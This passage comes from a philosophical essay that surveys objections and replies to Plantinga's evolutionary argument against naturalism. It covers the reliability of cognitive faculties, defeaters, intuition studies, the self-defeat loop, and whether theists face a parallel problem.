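The evidence is that naturalists disagree about metaphysical questions that Blondé considers simple. One is whether our universe is among many. Another is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? The philosopher Adam Elga answered one third, and David Lewis answered one half. Blondé thinks Elga is plainly right and that his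 answer implies there are infinitely many observers, a conclusion many naturalists won't accept without observational evidence.

This evidence is weak. Blondé picked the disputes because they are disputes, so they can't show how often people get metaphysics wrong. By his own definition, Sleeping Beauty's confidence about a coin is not a metaphysical belief. He also says the disagreements exist whether or not N&E is true. They may be a reason for everyone to be modest about metaphysics, but they don't show that unguided evolution is the cause.

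The story about selection is more plausible, though Blondé admits that it is only a story. It gives naturalists reason to doubt that they have a special talent for metaphysics. But people can be good at things their ancestors never did. Humans did not evolve to play chess, yet some play it very well, because they have general abilities and find out when they make mistakes. If people are not good at metaphysics, this is probably more because their mistakes go uncorrected than because their ancestors were not selected for it.

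Blondé's reasons may also undermine his own argument. De Cruz and colleagues point out that philosophical arguments have no obvious effect on fitness either, so anyone who dismisses all beliefs without such an effect must also dismiss the argument for doing so. Blondé's definition exempts his argument, since the argument isn't about whether non-natural entities exist, but his account of selection still counts against it. Knowing the argument's first premise would not have helped our ancestors impress a mate any more than a theory of the multiverse would.

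### Can science go beyond common sense?

One reply is that we use the same rules of inference for practical and theoretical questions. Fitelson and Sober's example is modus ponens, which lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. A hunter uses it when he reasons that if the tracks are fresh, the deer is close, and then sees that they are fresh and concludes that the deer is close. A biologist uses the same rule to reason about fossils. De Cruz and colleagues make a similar point about skills, citing the philosopher David Papineau's suggestion that selection improved our ability to find causes and to choose means to our ends. Such skills affect survival, even though the theories we form with them may not.

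This answers Balfour's complaint that selection could favour hunting but not abstract thought, at least if both use the same abilities. It helps much less with metaphysics, because a valid rule guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true. Someone might argue that if science has never needed God, there is no God, and science has never needed God, so there is no God. The argument is valid by modus ponens, but a theist will reject the first premise, and skill at tracking deer does not help us decide whether that premise is true.

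Plantinga assumes that we arrived at evolution and naturalism by our native faculties alone. The philosopher Paul Churchland replied that those faculties are not what justifies our belief in evolution. As DeStefano (2023) explains in *Plantinga's Innocent Assumption*, Churchland credits the sciences with giving us better ways of evaluating theories and "artificial sensory modalities", meaning instruments that detect what our senses can't.

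Instruments let us settle theoretical questions by answering everyday ones, and temperature is a good example. De Cruz and colleagues describe how the skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, as well as two kinds that respond to painful extremes. The mix varies from one part of the body to another. These receptors protect the body well but measure temperature poorly. With a thermometer, we only have to see where a line stops on a scale, which is the sort of thing we are good at.

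Plantinga would object, as he did about the laboratory at MIT, that we need our own faculties to build and read the thermometer. That objection is fair if even everyday perception is in doubt, but it has little force once reliable perception is granted, as Blondé grants it. DeStefano thinks Churchland's reply succeeds for evolution, but treats it as a further question whether the reply also protects naturalism. Instruments cannot show whether anything exists beyond the natural world.

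Scientists also correct one another. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. If they all share the same bias, asking 101 people is hardly better than asking one. Mutual criticism improves on our faculties only if they are already better than chance and people's mistakes are not all alike. Experiments can reveal a mistake that every scientist has made, but we have no comparable way of finding out whether our judgments in metaphysics are better or worse than chance.

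Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of a "foundationalist fallacy", the assumption that if the foundations of our knowledge are at all insecure, everything built on them must collapse. They reply that we can start with modest confidence in our senses and reasoning, use them to gather evidence, and adjust our confidence as the evidence comes in. Evolutionary theory came from generations of people working together with mathematics, microscopes and written records. It also conflicts with our intuitions, which we would not expect if it were simply a product of them. People tend to think that each species has a fixed inner nature, but Darwin treated a species as a varying population.

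The charge is not quite fair to Plantinga, who sets the threshold for reliability well below perfection. If the content of our beliefs had nothing to do with the world, gathering more evidence would only give us more false beliefs. But Boudry and Vlerick are right that low overall reliability need not discredit a particular theory. A community with very poor intuitions about motion, disease and the stars could still work out the truth about them, as long as its members could see, count and remember well enough to notice when a prediction failed.

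### Intuitions that survive a science education

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, studied how far scientific training overcomes intuition. They asked 65 American college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten topics, with 20 on each. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". The researchers matched the two sets for wording and length so that neither would be harder to read. The table gives the results for six of the topics.

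| Subject | Correct when intuition agrees with science | Correct when it conflicts | Average time when it agrees | Average time when it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 2.83 s | 3.35 s |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 3.67 s | 3.77 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.46 s | 3.70 s |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 3.59 s | 4.15 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.00 s | 4.15 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |

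The students were less accurate in all ten subjects when intuition conflicted with science. That could be because some of them had never learned the science, since they had taken an average of only 2.2 college courses in science or mathematics. The response times are better evidence. Even when the researchers counted only correct answers, the students were significantly slower on the conflicting statements in nine of the ten subjects, so it seems that people who know the right answer still have to overcome the intuitive one. The same researchers published a larger study, with 150 students, in 2012, according to Scientific American.

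Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a lesson that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Afterwards the students were more accurate about the counterintuitive statements, but no faster at judging them. They also report that science professors show the same lag, though many of the statements tested were outside the professors' fields.

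This gives a sceptic some support. On evolution, where intuition misled them, the students did slightly worse than chance, and education seems to suppress such intuitions without removing them. But natural selection may not be to blame for all of these intuitions. The belief that 1/17 is greater than 1/9, for example, presumably comes from learning to count before learning fractions.

But the researchers could mark the answers only because scientists had already worked out which intuitions were wrong. Nieminen, Boudry and colleagues (2017), in *Biblical and Theistic Arguments Against the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, argue more generally that we can detect biases only against a background of accurate belief. Someone who cites these experiments as evidence of human error therefore trusts a good deal of human science. Shtulman and Young's lesson also made people more accurate even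 though the intuitions remained, which is what Boudry and Vlerick would predict. Neither study shows how well people do on questions such as whether God exists, because there are no agreed answers to mark them against.

### Claims that nobody can test

Vlerick and Broadbent propose a test, taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton, for whether we can trust a method in a given field: "if the conclusion had not been true, you would have noticed". Comparing a thermometer with other thermometers can reveal that it is wrong, while comparing it only with its own past readings will make it seem fine however bad it is. We can likewise use our faculties to check our faculties, provided that the check could have shown them to be unreliable. Experiments on human reasoning meet this condition, because they often find that people reason badly.

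Evolutionary theory does well on this test. If it were false, we might have found the bones of mammals in rocks older than the first fish, or genes that didn't fit any family tree. Wilkins and Griffiths's indirect bridge, Churchland's instruments, and Boudry and Vlerick's gradual improvement each give us ways to notice a mistake.

Naturalism is harder to assess because it rules out many different things. If a God reliably healed the sick when people prayed, hospital records would probably show it. The lack of such evidence counts in favour of naturalism, so naturalism is at least partly testable. Naturalism as Plantinga defined it in 2011 does not rule out a God who has no causal role in the world. The difficult case is a God who acts without leaving any sign that we could recognise. Plantinga allows that God might have arranged the mutations that led to human beings. If the arrangement looked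 exactly like chance, we would not have noticed it.

De Cruz and colleagues suggest that we can treat naturalism as a well-established but provisional result of science, because natural explanations have succeeded so consistently. Blondé objects to this kind of defence, arguing that the success of scientific methods doesn't show that nothing lies beyond their reach, and that such a bold claim requires proof. Proof is too much to ask, since scientists haven't proved their general theories either. But he is right that a long run of natural explanations mainly gives us reason to expect more of them. It is much weaker evidence about whether there is a God whose actions would look natural to us.

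A naturalist can still argue from simplicity that we shouldn't believe in hidden guidance if we can explain everything without it. In science, we can check whether simpler theories tend to make better predictions, but not whether simplicity is a good guide to things that make no observable difference. If the naturalist thinks simplicity is not a good guide there, she should be less confident that nothing guided evolution, but she would have no new reason to doubt that evolution happened or that tigers are dangerous.

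## Does a low probability of reliability undermine everything a naturalist believes?

Suppose that Plantinga's first step succeeds and P(R|N&E) is low or inscrutable. A naturalist might still reply that improbable things happen all the time and that reliable minds are one of them. Plantinga therefore has to show that accepting N&E gives her a reason to stop trusting her mind, that this doubt spreads to her other beliefs, and that she can't get rid of it.

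### A thermometer, a radio and a drug

Plantinga argues mainly by analogy. He describes people who plainly ought to stop trusting some source of information, and says that the naturalist is in the same position. One is the owner of the thermometer from the saboteur's factory. Another is an explorer on a distant planet who finds something that looks like a radio. It produces English sentences about matters she knows nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast the morning he crossed the Rubicon. She believes them until she remembers that she has no idea who made the device or what it is for. Plantinga uses both examples to defend his argument for the case where the probability of reliability is inscrutable.

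Neither example concerns a person's own mind, so Plantinga imagines a drug called XX that makes most people who take it unreliable about everything. He says that someone who believes she has taken XX can't go on trusting her faculties, even if a few people are immune. Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, thinks the whole argument depends on this analogy.

Nunley also quotes a principle from Plantinga's 2002 replies. Roughly, if you have an undefeated reason to doubt that a source is reliable, you have a defeater for any belief that you think comes only from that source. Few people would dispute this, but it applies only once the naturalist has begun to distrust her faculties. To argue that she should distrust them, Plantinga relies on the drug example and on his imaginary evolved creatures, whose reliability he thinks she should treat as a guide to her own.

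Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, objects to these comparisons because we have no reason to think the imaginary creatures reliable before we hear how they evolved, whereas the naturalist was already justified in trusting her own mind. As a fairer comparison, he offers a telephone that you have used for years without trouble before you learn that nearly all phones from the same company are unreliable. You would still believe that your phone works and conclude that you had been lucky.

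According to Nunley, Plantinga replies that you judge a phone with faculties that are not in doubt, whereas the naturalist would have to use her faculties to judge those same faculties. To see why this matters, suppose that 95 percent of the company's phones are unreliable, that an unreliable phone connects half its calls, and that a reliable one connects them all. Ten successful calls in a row raise the probability that yours is reliable from 0.05 to 0.98. Now suppose that XX affects 95 percent of those who take it, and that they all feel normal. You are equally likely to feel normal whether or not the drug has affected you, so the probability that you are immune stays at 0.05.

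The naturalist is like the owner of the phone if she would probably have had different evidence had her mind been unreliable. If she would have had the same evidence, she is like the person who took the drug.

### Sweat, playing cards and total evidence

The "perspiration objection" takes its name from an example. Given only N&E, it is improbable that the function of sweating is to cool the body. That gives nobody less reason to believe it is, because we have other evidence. Fitelson and Sober make a similar point with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds is 1 in 52, but if you draw it, you shouldn't conclude that something was wrong with the pack or the draw. Nor should you doubt that you drew the seven, since you can see it. Merricks uses the example of a poker hand, where the chance of being dealt any particular five cards is about 1 in 2.6 million.

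These examples illustrate the rule of total evidence, which is that we should base our confidence in a claim on everything relevant that we know. In 1993 Plantinga wrote that the naturalist "has no other information about R". Fitelson and Sober reply that the argument depends on this assumption and that he never defends it.

Plantinga accepts that a low conditional probability does not always produce a defeater, but he restricts what the naturalist may add to her evidence. The philosopher Carl Ginet suggested that the naturalist could make the reliability of our minds a tenet of naturalism. Timothy O'Connor suggested that she could believe in some unknown fact about evolution that made reliable minds likely. In Nunley's account, Plantinga answers that if such additions were legitimate, nobody would ever have to give up a belief. He imagines a visitor to a factory who sees widgets that look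 red on an assembly line. Someone she trusts then tells her that a special light makes them all look red. She can't save her belief that they are red by deciding that these particular widgets happen to be red.

That answers Ginet and O'Connor, but not someone who has looked at her card. The naturalist needs evidence she can use without simply assuming her mind is reliable. The philosopher Richard Otte lets her count the fact that she has certain experiences as evidence, as long as she doesn't assume they are accurate. Nunley reports that Otte thinks this will not help her, because evolutionary theory gives us no reason to expect creatures with such experiences to be mostly right.

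It seems too pessimistic to conclude that a naturalist has reason to doubt every belief. Draper points out that our faculties evolved at different times, yet the beliefs they produce are mostly consistent and often overlap. A ball that looks round also feels round. If sight and touch each produced beliefs that had nothing to do with the ball, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence. Agreement can't reveal an error that all our faculties share, such as the belief that everything is a witch, but people who made that error could still be right about where a tiger was.

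The lower P(R|N&E) is, the more evidence the naturalist needs. If it is 0.41, evidence that is 13 times as likely with reliable faculties as with unreliable ones raises the probability of R to 0.9. If it is 10<sup>-58</sup>, as in Plantinga's calculation with a thousand independent beliefs, no ordinary evidence will be enough.

### Does the evidence for R already rely on R?

Plantinga can reply as he did about the laboratory at MIT. The naturalist needs her memory to compare how the ball looked with how it felt, and her reason to see what their agreement shows. He calls such arguments epistemically circular, a term he takes from the philosopher William Alston. R need not be a premise, but she could trust the premises only if she already trusted her faculties.

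R is unusual in this respect, but not unique. We can check our eyes by touch and one person's memory against another's diary, but we can't check memory in general without using it, because we must remember what words mean to read the diary. The same goes for reasoning. Everyone relies on memory and reason without an independent proof that they work, and Plantinga doesn't think this irrational. He holds that belief in R is properly basic, meaning a person can reasonably hold it without inferring it from anything else.

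So circularity can't discredit the naturalist's evidence unless it discredits everyone's. It matters only if she already has a reason to doubt that her mind is reliable. David Silver, another critic Nunley discusses, similarly thinks that a circular argument cannot rescue a belief that already has a defeater, but may be harmless otherwise. Plantinga's reply therefore explains why the naturalist could not argue her way back to trusting her mind after losing that trust. It does not show that she should lose it, and those who raise the perspiration objection deny that she should.

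Michael Bergmann argues that the naturalist has support for R that does not come from an argument. According to Nunley, Bergmann draws on Thomas Reid, who thought that we reasonably hold some beliefs without inferring them, and that we can recognise these beliefs because denying them strikes us as ridiculous. Plantinga accepts that this kind of support can outweigh strong evidence. In one of his examples, all the public evidence suggests that you stole a letter yesterday afternoon, but you clearly remember walking in the wilderness at the time, so you may go on believing that you are innocent. Bergmann thinks that the naturalist may likewise go on believing R, even if P(R|N&E) is low.

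Plantinga answers that our minds would make us trust them whether or not they were reliable. He compares this trust to the conviction of a traveller lost in the mountains that a friendly village is nearby. Her conviction may keep her walking, and her mind may be working as it should in producing it, but neither is a reason to think the village exists.

He is right about the feeling of ridicule, which someone who had taken XX would presumably share. But the memory of the walk is different, because people don't usually have clear memories of walks they never took. Bergmann's case is weak if it rests only on how absurd it seems to doubt R, but much stronger if the naturalist may also count particular perceptions and memories, which she would expect to go wrong if her mind were unreliable.

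### When the probability is unknown

Plantinga needs a separate argument for the case where P(R|N&E) is inscrutable, since a naturalist who can't estimate this probability has not learned that it is low. Fitelson and Sober point out that many people who understand special relativity have no idea how probable the theory is given that birds fly, and that this gives them no reason to doubt it.

A defender will say that birds have nothing to do with relativity, whereas N&E is about where our faculties came from. Merricks considers a rule that would apply only to beliefs about the origin of one's faculties. He thinks some rule like this is Plantinga's best hope, but admits he has failed to find a plausible one.

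Draper thinks the argument fails because its first step is that the probability is "low or inscrutable", not simply "low". He grants that the naturalist could not rationally believe R if the probability were low, but he holds that it is inscrutable and that this should not trouble her. If you had no reason to trust the thermometer in the first place, you still have none after learning about the factory, but you are unlike the naturalist, who starts with a rational belief in R. If you did have a good reason, and it did not depend on a mistake about where the thermometer came from, then completely unhelpful information about its origin gives you no reason to change your mind.

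This answers the radio example, since the explorer never had a good reason to trust the radio. It is less convincing for the thermometer, because it is useful to learn that the factory's owner is trying to make bad instruments. If you trusted the thermometer only because most thermometers work, you no longer have a good reason to trust it. If it had agreed with three others all winter, you could go on using it. The naturalist believes that nobody designed her mind to find the truth, but she does not believe that anyone sabotaged it. Most people also trusted their eyes long before they had any opinion about where eyes came from.

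Draper adds that the probability of R becomes inscrutable for anyone if we leave out enough of what they believe. For a theist who thinks God worked through evolution, the probability of R given evolution alone, leaving open whether anyone guided it, is inscrutable too. She need not worry, because she also believes that God worked through it. Similarly, a naturalist who thinks that beliefs affect behaviour because of their content can include that in the estimate, and Draper thinks R is then probable.

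Plantinga makes an even stronger claim about inscrutability. He says you have a defeater for R if you have merely considered the possibility that a demon gave you mostly false beliefs and have no opinion about how probable it is. By that standard, many people who have read Descartes should stop trusting their minds, whether or not they are naturalists. Merricks replies that someone who knows R can use it to rule out the demon. Plantinga can't object that she doesn't know R, because his argument is supposed to establish that.

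Plantinga therefore needs the probability to be low, and the most that his weighted average supports is that nobody can estimate it.

### From R to everything else

Suppose the naturalist stops believing R, the claim that the great majority of her beliefs are true. Fitelson and Sober point out that she might still believe that at least half of them are. They say that to make her give up all her beliefs, Plantinga would have to defeat even the claim that a non-negligible minority of them are true.

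If a newspaper gets half its stories right and you can't tell which half, you shouldn't believe any story merely because it appeared there. You have reason to doubt every story, even though they aren't all false. But if you find that the paper's football coverage is reliable and its financial coverage isn't, you can believe the football results. Similarly, a naturalist who can tell her more reliable faculties from her less reliable ones may trust the beliefs that the more reliable ones produce.

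The size of the doubt matters too. Suppose that 90 percent of a creature's beliefs are true if its faculties are reliable, and half are true if they are not. If the probability of R is 0.41, the probability that a belief chosen at random is true is

(0.41 × 0.9) + (0.59 × 0.5) = 0.369 + 0.295 = 0.664

Someone who accepted these figures and had no other evidence should be much less sure of things than most of us are, but she would not have to suspend judgement about everything. Philosophers use the term "partial defeater" for a reason to hold a belief less firmly without giving it up. Anthony Peressini suggested that Plantinga's argument might supply only a partial defeater.

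Nunley replies that a belief which undermines itself always defeats itself completely. He compares it to a cast-iron life preserver, which is no use to a drowning man however loosely he holds it. But a belief can weaken its own support without destroying it. For example, someone who reads in a magazine that a tenth of its claims are wrong has reason to be slightly less sure of that figure, but not to ignore it.

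Reiter (2000), in *Plantinga on the Epistemic Implications of Naturalism*, argues that if Plantinga is right, naturalists who have understood his argument know nothing at all. Reiter finds it plausible that they do know some things, such as "I exist" and 2 + 2 = 4 (examples Nunley quotes), so he infers that Plantinga's argument is unsound.

Reiter's inference doesn't show which step is wrong, but his example of existence does show one small mistake. Nobody can falsely believe that they exist, so that belief is true however bad the faculties that produced it, and the doubt can't extend to every belief. Plantinga could concede this exception and lose very little, since he mainly wants the doubt to apply to N&E.

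### The loop

A naturalist who doubts R on Plantinga's grounds should also doubt N&E and her estimate of P(R|N&E). But those were her reasons for doubting R. Without them she can trust her mind again, and then N&E looks as well supported as before, so her doubt about R comes back.

Plantinga first imagined a person going round this loop over time. Critics replied that the doubt never becomes final, and that a sensible person would foresee the loop and avoid it. Nunley reports that Plantinga then changed his account. Plantinga now says that the naturalist can see the whole pattern at once, and that each step that removes the doubt relies on R again. In his words, "The defeater gets defeated, all right, but the defeatee remains defeated too."

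Peressini finds this arbitrary. We can say that N&E is defeated, because the naturalist can never accept it without also having a reason to doubt it. We could equally say that it is not defeated, because each of those reasons is itself defeated.

If a village noticeboard carries a notice reading "Never believe this board", and you know nothing else about the board, you can't sensibly accept the notice on the board's authority. But once you reject it, you no longer have a reason to doubt the poster next to it about Saturday's market. Similarly, the loop suggests that nobody can comfortably believe both N&E and that N&E makes their own mind untrustworthy. It doesn't follow that someone who notices this should keep doubting everything.

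The loop also does not determine which belief the naturalist should give up. Plantinga wants it to be N&E. Alston suggested that R has better support than N&E, so R might defeat N&E instead of the other way round. She would then give up naturalism or evolution but keep her trust in her mind. Plantinga might welcome that result, although he predicted that all her beliefs would collapse. She could also give up the low estimate of P(R|N&E). She may have found the case for it persuasive, but it depends on difficult claims about how a belief's content is related to neurons. Another critic, Thomas McHugh Reed, cited G. E. Moore's view that an argument fails if it is easier to doubt its premises than to accept its conclusion.

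Fitelson and Sober think that one of Plantinga's own principles protects the naturalist. In his 1994 manuscript he said, in effect, that one belief cannot defeat another if the believer rationally thinks that the second supports the first. Many naturalists think that R partly supports N&E. But this principle also protects someone who has taken XX, because her belief that she took it depends on trusting her eyes and memory. If she ought to doubt her faculties, the principle is wrong.

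The drug case also differs from N&E in when you get your evidence. If you read the label before you swallowed XX, you learned what it does while your mind was sound. Taking the drug does not weaken that evidence, so your reason for doubt is stable. The naturalist has no such earlier period, because she learned about evolution with the same evolved faculties that she is now supposed to doubt. The cases would match if someone had put XX in your first bottle of milk and you had learned everything you know about it afterwards. You would then be in the same loop as the naturalist, and it is much less obvious what you should believe.

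Cross also thinks the comparison with the drug is ambiguous, and argues that the naturalist has a hopeful reply on any reading. He adds that even if Plantinga convinces a naturalist, she cannot rationally conclude that naturalism is false, because she would have to reason with a mind she no longer trusts. James Van Cleve doubts that merely suspending belief in N&E would help her, because for all she knew, N&E might still be true.

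How much that would matter depends on how likely she thinks N&E is. Suppose she has no other evidence about R and gives it a probability of 0.41 if N&E is true and 0.9 if it is false. If she gives N&E a probability of 0.5, her confidence in R should be 0.655, and that position is stable. If she gives N&E a probability of 0.95, her confidence in R should be only about 0.43. She would then be nearly certain of a theory while thinking her mind is probably unreliable, which is the position Plantinga finds absurd.

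Cross thinks the dispute has lasted because it depends on at least four larger disputes. One is whether we have, or will soon have, a good naturalist theory of content. Another is how far our best philosophical theories, while still unfinished, should affect what we believe about their subjects. The other two are about how to treat evidence about the origins of our beliefs, and whether a person's inner states are specially protected against sceptical doubts. Cross admits that some fairly plausible answers would allow Plantinga's argument to be sound, but he finds those that would make it unsound much more plausible.

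The naturalist can't yet explain how the content of a belief causes a hand to move, but she can reasonably believe that it does. People reasonably believed that aspirin relieved headaches long before anyone knew how it worked.

### Trust as a hinge

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that some of our convictions are like the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. An accountant checking a column of figures assumes that the ink does not rearrange itself while she looks away. She has not investigated this, and if she seriously doubted it, she could not check the figures. In *The evolutionary argument against naturalism*, DeVito and McNabb (2022) draw on Duncan Pritchard's work on scepticism to argue, against Plantinga, that the reliability of one's own faculties is a hinge commitment and is therefore exempt from rational evaluation. A naturalist who agrees can deny that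 N&E gives her a reason to doubt R.

Bergmann says that R has enough support to resist the doubt, while DeVito and McNabb say that R is not the kind of commitment we hold or give up for reasons. Their view also explains why nobody can produce non-circular evidence for R, and why that need not be a problem.

The difficulty with exempting R from rational evaluation is that a woman who believes she has taken the drug XX would then have no reason to doubt her mind. O'Connor accepts something close to this, and says she should go on trusting her mind. Plantinga objects that nobody could then reasonably conclude that they were going insane, though people sometimes do.

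A defender of hinges can reply that such people still trust some of their faculties. A man who fears he is becoming psychotic distrusts the voices, but he trusts his memory of when they began, and he calls a doctor. The woman who has taken XX would probably call one too. If she tried to doubt everything at once, she would also doubt that she had taken the drug.

This suggests that only something weaker than R must stay fixed. A person who doubts part of her mind has to rely on some other part, but she need not assume that three quarters of her beliefs are true. The naturalist can therefore reject the demand that she doubt everything, but she still has to ask how good she is at judging what ultimately exists, because naturalism is itself such a judgement.

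## Is a believer in God any better placed?

Plantinga thinks his argument does not apply to people who believe in God, because their view of where human minds came from gives them a reason to expect those minds to be reliable. In traditional Christian and Jewish thought, God created human beings in his own image. Plantinga takes this to mean, among other things, that God made us able to know our surroundings through perception, the past through memory and testimony, and mathematics through reason, as well as truths about morality and God. He quotes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that rational creatures imitate God especially in being able to understand.

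If God guided evolution towards such creatures, we would expect their minds to be reliable. Plantinga considers this highly probable given theism, though not certain. He allows that our faculties may fail at the limits of our powers, as in speculative physics, and that envy, greed and even mother love can distort our beliefs.

Plantinga's escape from the argument depends on a claim about God's intentions, not only on God's existence. Nunley explains that Plantinga distinguishes traditional theism from "austere" theism, the bare belief in an extremely powerful and knowledgeable being. Austere theism leaves open what this being wants, and Plantinga grants that someone who believed only this might have a defeater. An odd consequence, Nunley argues, is that such a person could not reasonably come to believe in a good God without first becoming an atheist, because until then she would have reason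 to distrust whatever led her to that belief.

### God's unknown reasons

The philosopher Jimmy Licon, whose abstract appears in Secular Frontier's *But Theists Do It Too*, points out that traditional theists think much about God's intentions is unknown to us, so for all we know, God wants us to have unreliable minds for the sake of some good we cannot grasp. Licon argues that unless the theist can rule this out, she must call the probability that our minds are reliable (R) inscrutable, and so give up all her beliefs, including her belief in God. He calls this the theistic parity reply.

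Many theists say that God may have reasons for permitting suffering that we don't know. A child's illness may look pointless, but they think we should not expect to understand everything God permits. Nieminen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to error. Perhaps finite beings could not cope with the truth, and God deceives them for their own good, as a parent might tell a small child that a dead hamster has gone to live on a farm. A theist who says we cannot judge what suffering God would permit needs some reason to think we can judge what errors God would permit.

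We can put the difficulty in the same form as Plantinga's weighted average. Let q be the probability, given theism, that God wants us to have mostly true beliefs. Suppose we borrow Plantinga's figures for naturalism, and put the probability of R at 0.9 if God does want this and 0.2 if he does not:

P(R|theism) = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

The result is greater than one half when q is greater than three sevenths. The naturalist's calculation had the same threshold, but the unknown there was the probability that the content of beliefs affects behaviour. A theist will say that q is close to 1, but she can't calculate it, just as the naturalist can't calculate that probability.

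A believer might say that God has told us what he wants. Nieminen and colleagues reply by citing passages in which the God of the Bible deceives people. In the first book of Kings, he puts a lying spirit in the mouths of King Ahab's prophets, and according to a letter to the Thessalonians, he will send some people a "strong delusion". These deceptions target particular people, usually wrongdoers, so they give little reason to think that most human beliefs are false. A stronger objection is that a God who meant to deceive everyone could also supply a reassuring scripture.

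Nunley gives a different defence, answering an earlier version of the objection by Thomas McHugh Reed. Reed argued that a mind can reflect God's mind very imperfectly, so even creatures who were wrong half the time might be in God's image. Nunley replies that this shows only that error is possible, which is no reason for doubt, just as the mere possibility that your watch is slow is no reason to distrust it. He thinks the naturalist does have a reason for doubt, because she believes the processes that formed her mind selected only for behaviour.

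Nunley seems right about possibilities, but Plantinga can't easily agree with him. Plantinga's standard for the deceiving demon was that a possibility of unknown probability is enough for a defeater, and by that standard a theist who has read Licon has a defeater too. If Plantinga relaxes the standard, an inscrutable probability no longer gives the naturalist a defeater, and Plantinga must show that P(R|N&E) is low. Nunley suggests that the theist's probability is inscrutable but that she may reasonably hold it to be high. This is hard to understand, because a probability she can reasonably call high is not inscrutable.

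### What each side may add

Carl Ginet asked why a naturalist may not add something that makes reliable minds likely, if a theist may add good intentions to the bare idea of a powerful being. Plantinga answered that the traditional theist starts by believing in a good God and infers from this that there is a powerful being. Similarly, suppose you know that you own an old Nissan and infer that you own a Japanese car. Few Japanese cars are old Nissans, so the probability that yours is one, given only that it is Japanese, is low. That gives you no reason to doubt that you own an old Nissan.

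This explains why the theist's further beliefs need not be invented to save her view. But few naturalists start from bare naturalism either. Before they read any philosophy, they believed that people go to the tap because they are thirsty and think water will come out. Plantinga himself was willing to grant that minds are probably reliable if beliefs affect behaviour in this way. So his defence of the theist seems to work for Draper's sensible naturalist too.

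Plantinga would object that materialism makes it hard to see how the content of a belief could affect anything. A naturalist can answer that the amount of suffering in the world makes it hard to see how a powerful God could be good. The naturalist and the believer in God each hold on to a belief without being able to fully explain how it fits with the rest of their views.

### The mistakes people actually make

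Human minds are reliable about some things and predictably wrong about others, and Fitelson and Sober argued that theism has no obvious advantage in explaining this mixture. Nieminen and colleagues cite William Ramsey's stronger claim that the mistakes favour naturalism. Unguided selection preserves whatever works well enough, so it should leave flaws that an intelligent designer would have avoided. Marques Segundo agrees and points out that even highly educated people believe absurd conspiracy theories.

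Theists have several possible answers. The distortions Plantinga lists, such as envy and greed, fit the Christian idea that sin has damaged human thinking. Marques Segundo mentions the suggestion that cognitive limits help in soul-making, in which people develop good character through difficulty. For example, someone who has been badly wrong may well become humbler and more patient with others.

These answers explain some errors better than others. Greed may explain why an investor believes in a fraudulent scheme, but not why most of us assume that a moving object contains a force that keeps it going. It is also hard to see how this assumption would improve anyone's character. A theist could say that God chose to work through natural selection and accepted its usual side effects. That is a reasonable answer, but it means we should expect the same side effects under theism as under naturalism,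 so they don't favor either view.

Each answer also makes q harder to estimate. If God tolerates mistakes about motion for reasons we can only guess at, we should be less confident about which other mistakes he would prevent.

### Guided evolution as an explanation

If biologists found that natural selection alone was unlikely to produce reliable minds, Plantinga would say that guided evolution was the better explanation. Long before Plantinga, Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to believe that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man".

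Marques Segundo thinks that biologists would, and should, treat the finding as a puzzle to solve within their existing methods. Some animals help others to their own disadvantage, which once seemed to count against natural selection. Biologists explained this with the theory of kin selection, according to which a gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives tend to carry copies of it.

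Marques Segundo borrows a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Scientists may rescue a theory by adding a new assumption if they can check that assumption independently. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers looked for that planet and found Neptune. Marques Segundo asks what we should expect to observe, besides reliable minds, if God made us in his image. An obvious prediction is that our minds would have few biases, but theists don't give up the hypothesis when they learn how many we have.

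Plantinga partly concedes the point. He says the biological evidence could fit equally well with a theory on which God arranged the mutations and one on which nobody did. He uses this to argue that the evidence can't show that evolution is unguided, but it follows that the evidence can't show that it is guided either. That leaves only the reliability of our minds to favour guidance, and the two sides dispute whether it does.

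Marques Segundo allows that theists could start a research programme with the basic assumption that God guided evolution, and judge it by its predictions. As far as he knows, nobody has yet built an evolutionary model on theistic assumptions. Plantinga could reply that he is comparing philosophical views and doesn't need a research programme in biology. If he does, he should be equally lenient towards O'Connor's naturalist, who trusts that some unknown fact about evolution made reliable minds likely.

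### Would God have a defeater too?

To avoid Wunder's problem about a God who exists necessarily, Hendricks replaced naturalism in the argument with the claim that no god ensured that creatures' minds are reliable. Hendricks and Anderson (2020) found in *Does the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism Defeat God's Beliefs?* that this change has a strange consequence.

They first argue that evolution is no longer essential to Plantinga's argument. If nobody ensured that a mind is reliable, they say, his calculation already makes its reliability very improbable, because it gives each belief even odds of being true. But nobody ensured that God's mind is reliable. God knows this, since he knows everything, so he seems to have a defeater for all his beliefs.

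Hendricks and Anderson consider four ways out:

- **God knows that he is omniscient.** An omniscient being can't be mistaken, so this makes his reliability certain. But Plantinga forbids the naturalist to save R by adding a belief that guarantees it, and God would be doing the same.
- **God knows that nothing could defeat his trust in his own mind.** Human beings can take drugs that damage their thinking, and God can't. The objection is that a demigod who saw a 1 percent chance of such a defeater would then have to doubt everything, while God, at 0 percent, need doubt nothing. One of the two authors finds it implausible that so small a difference could matter so much.
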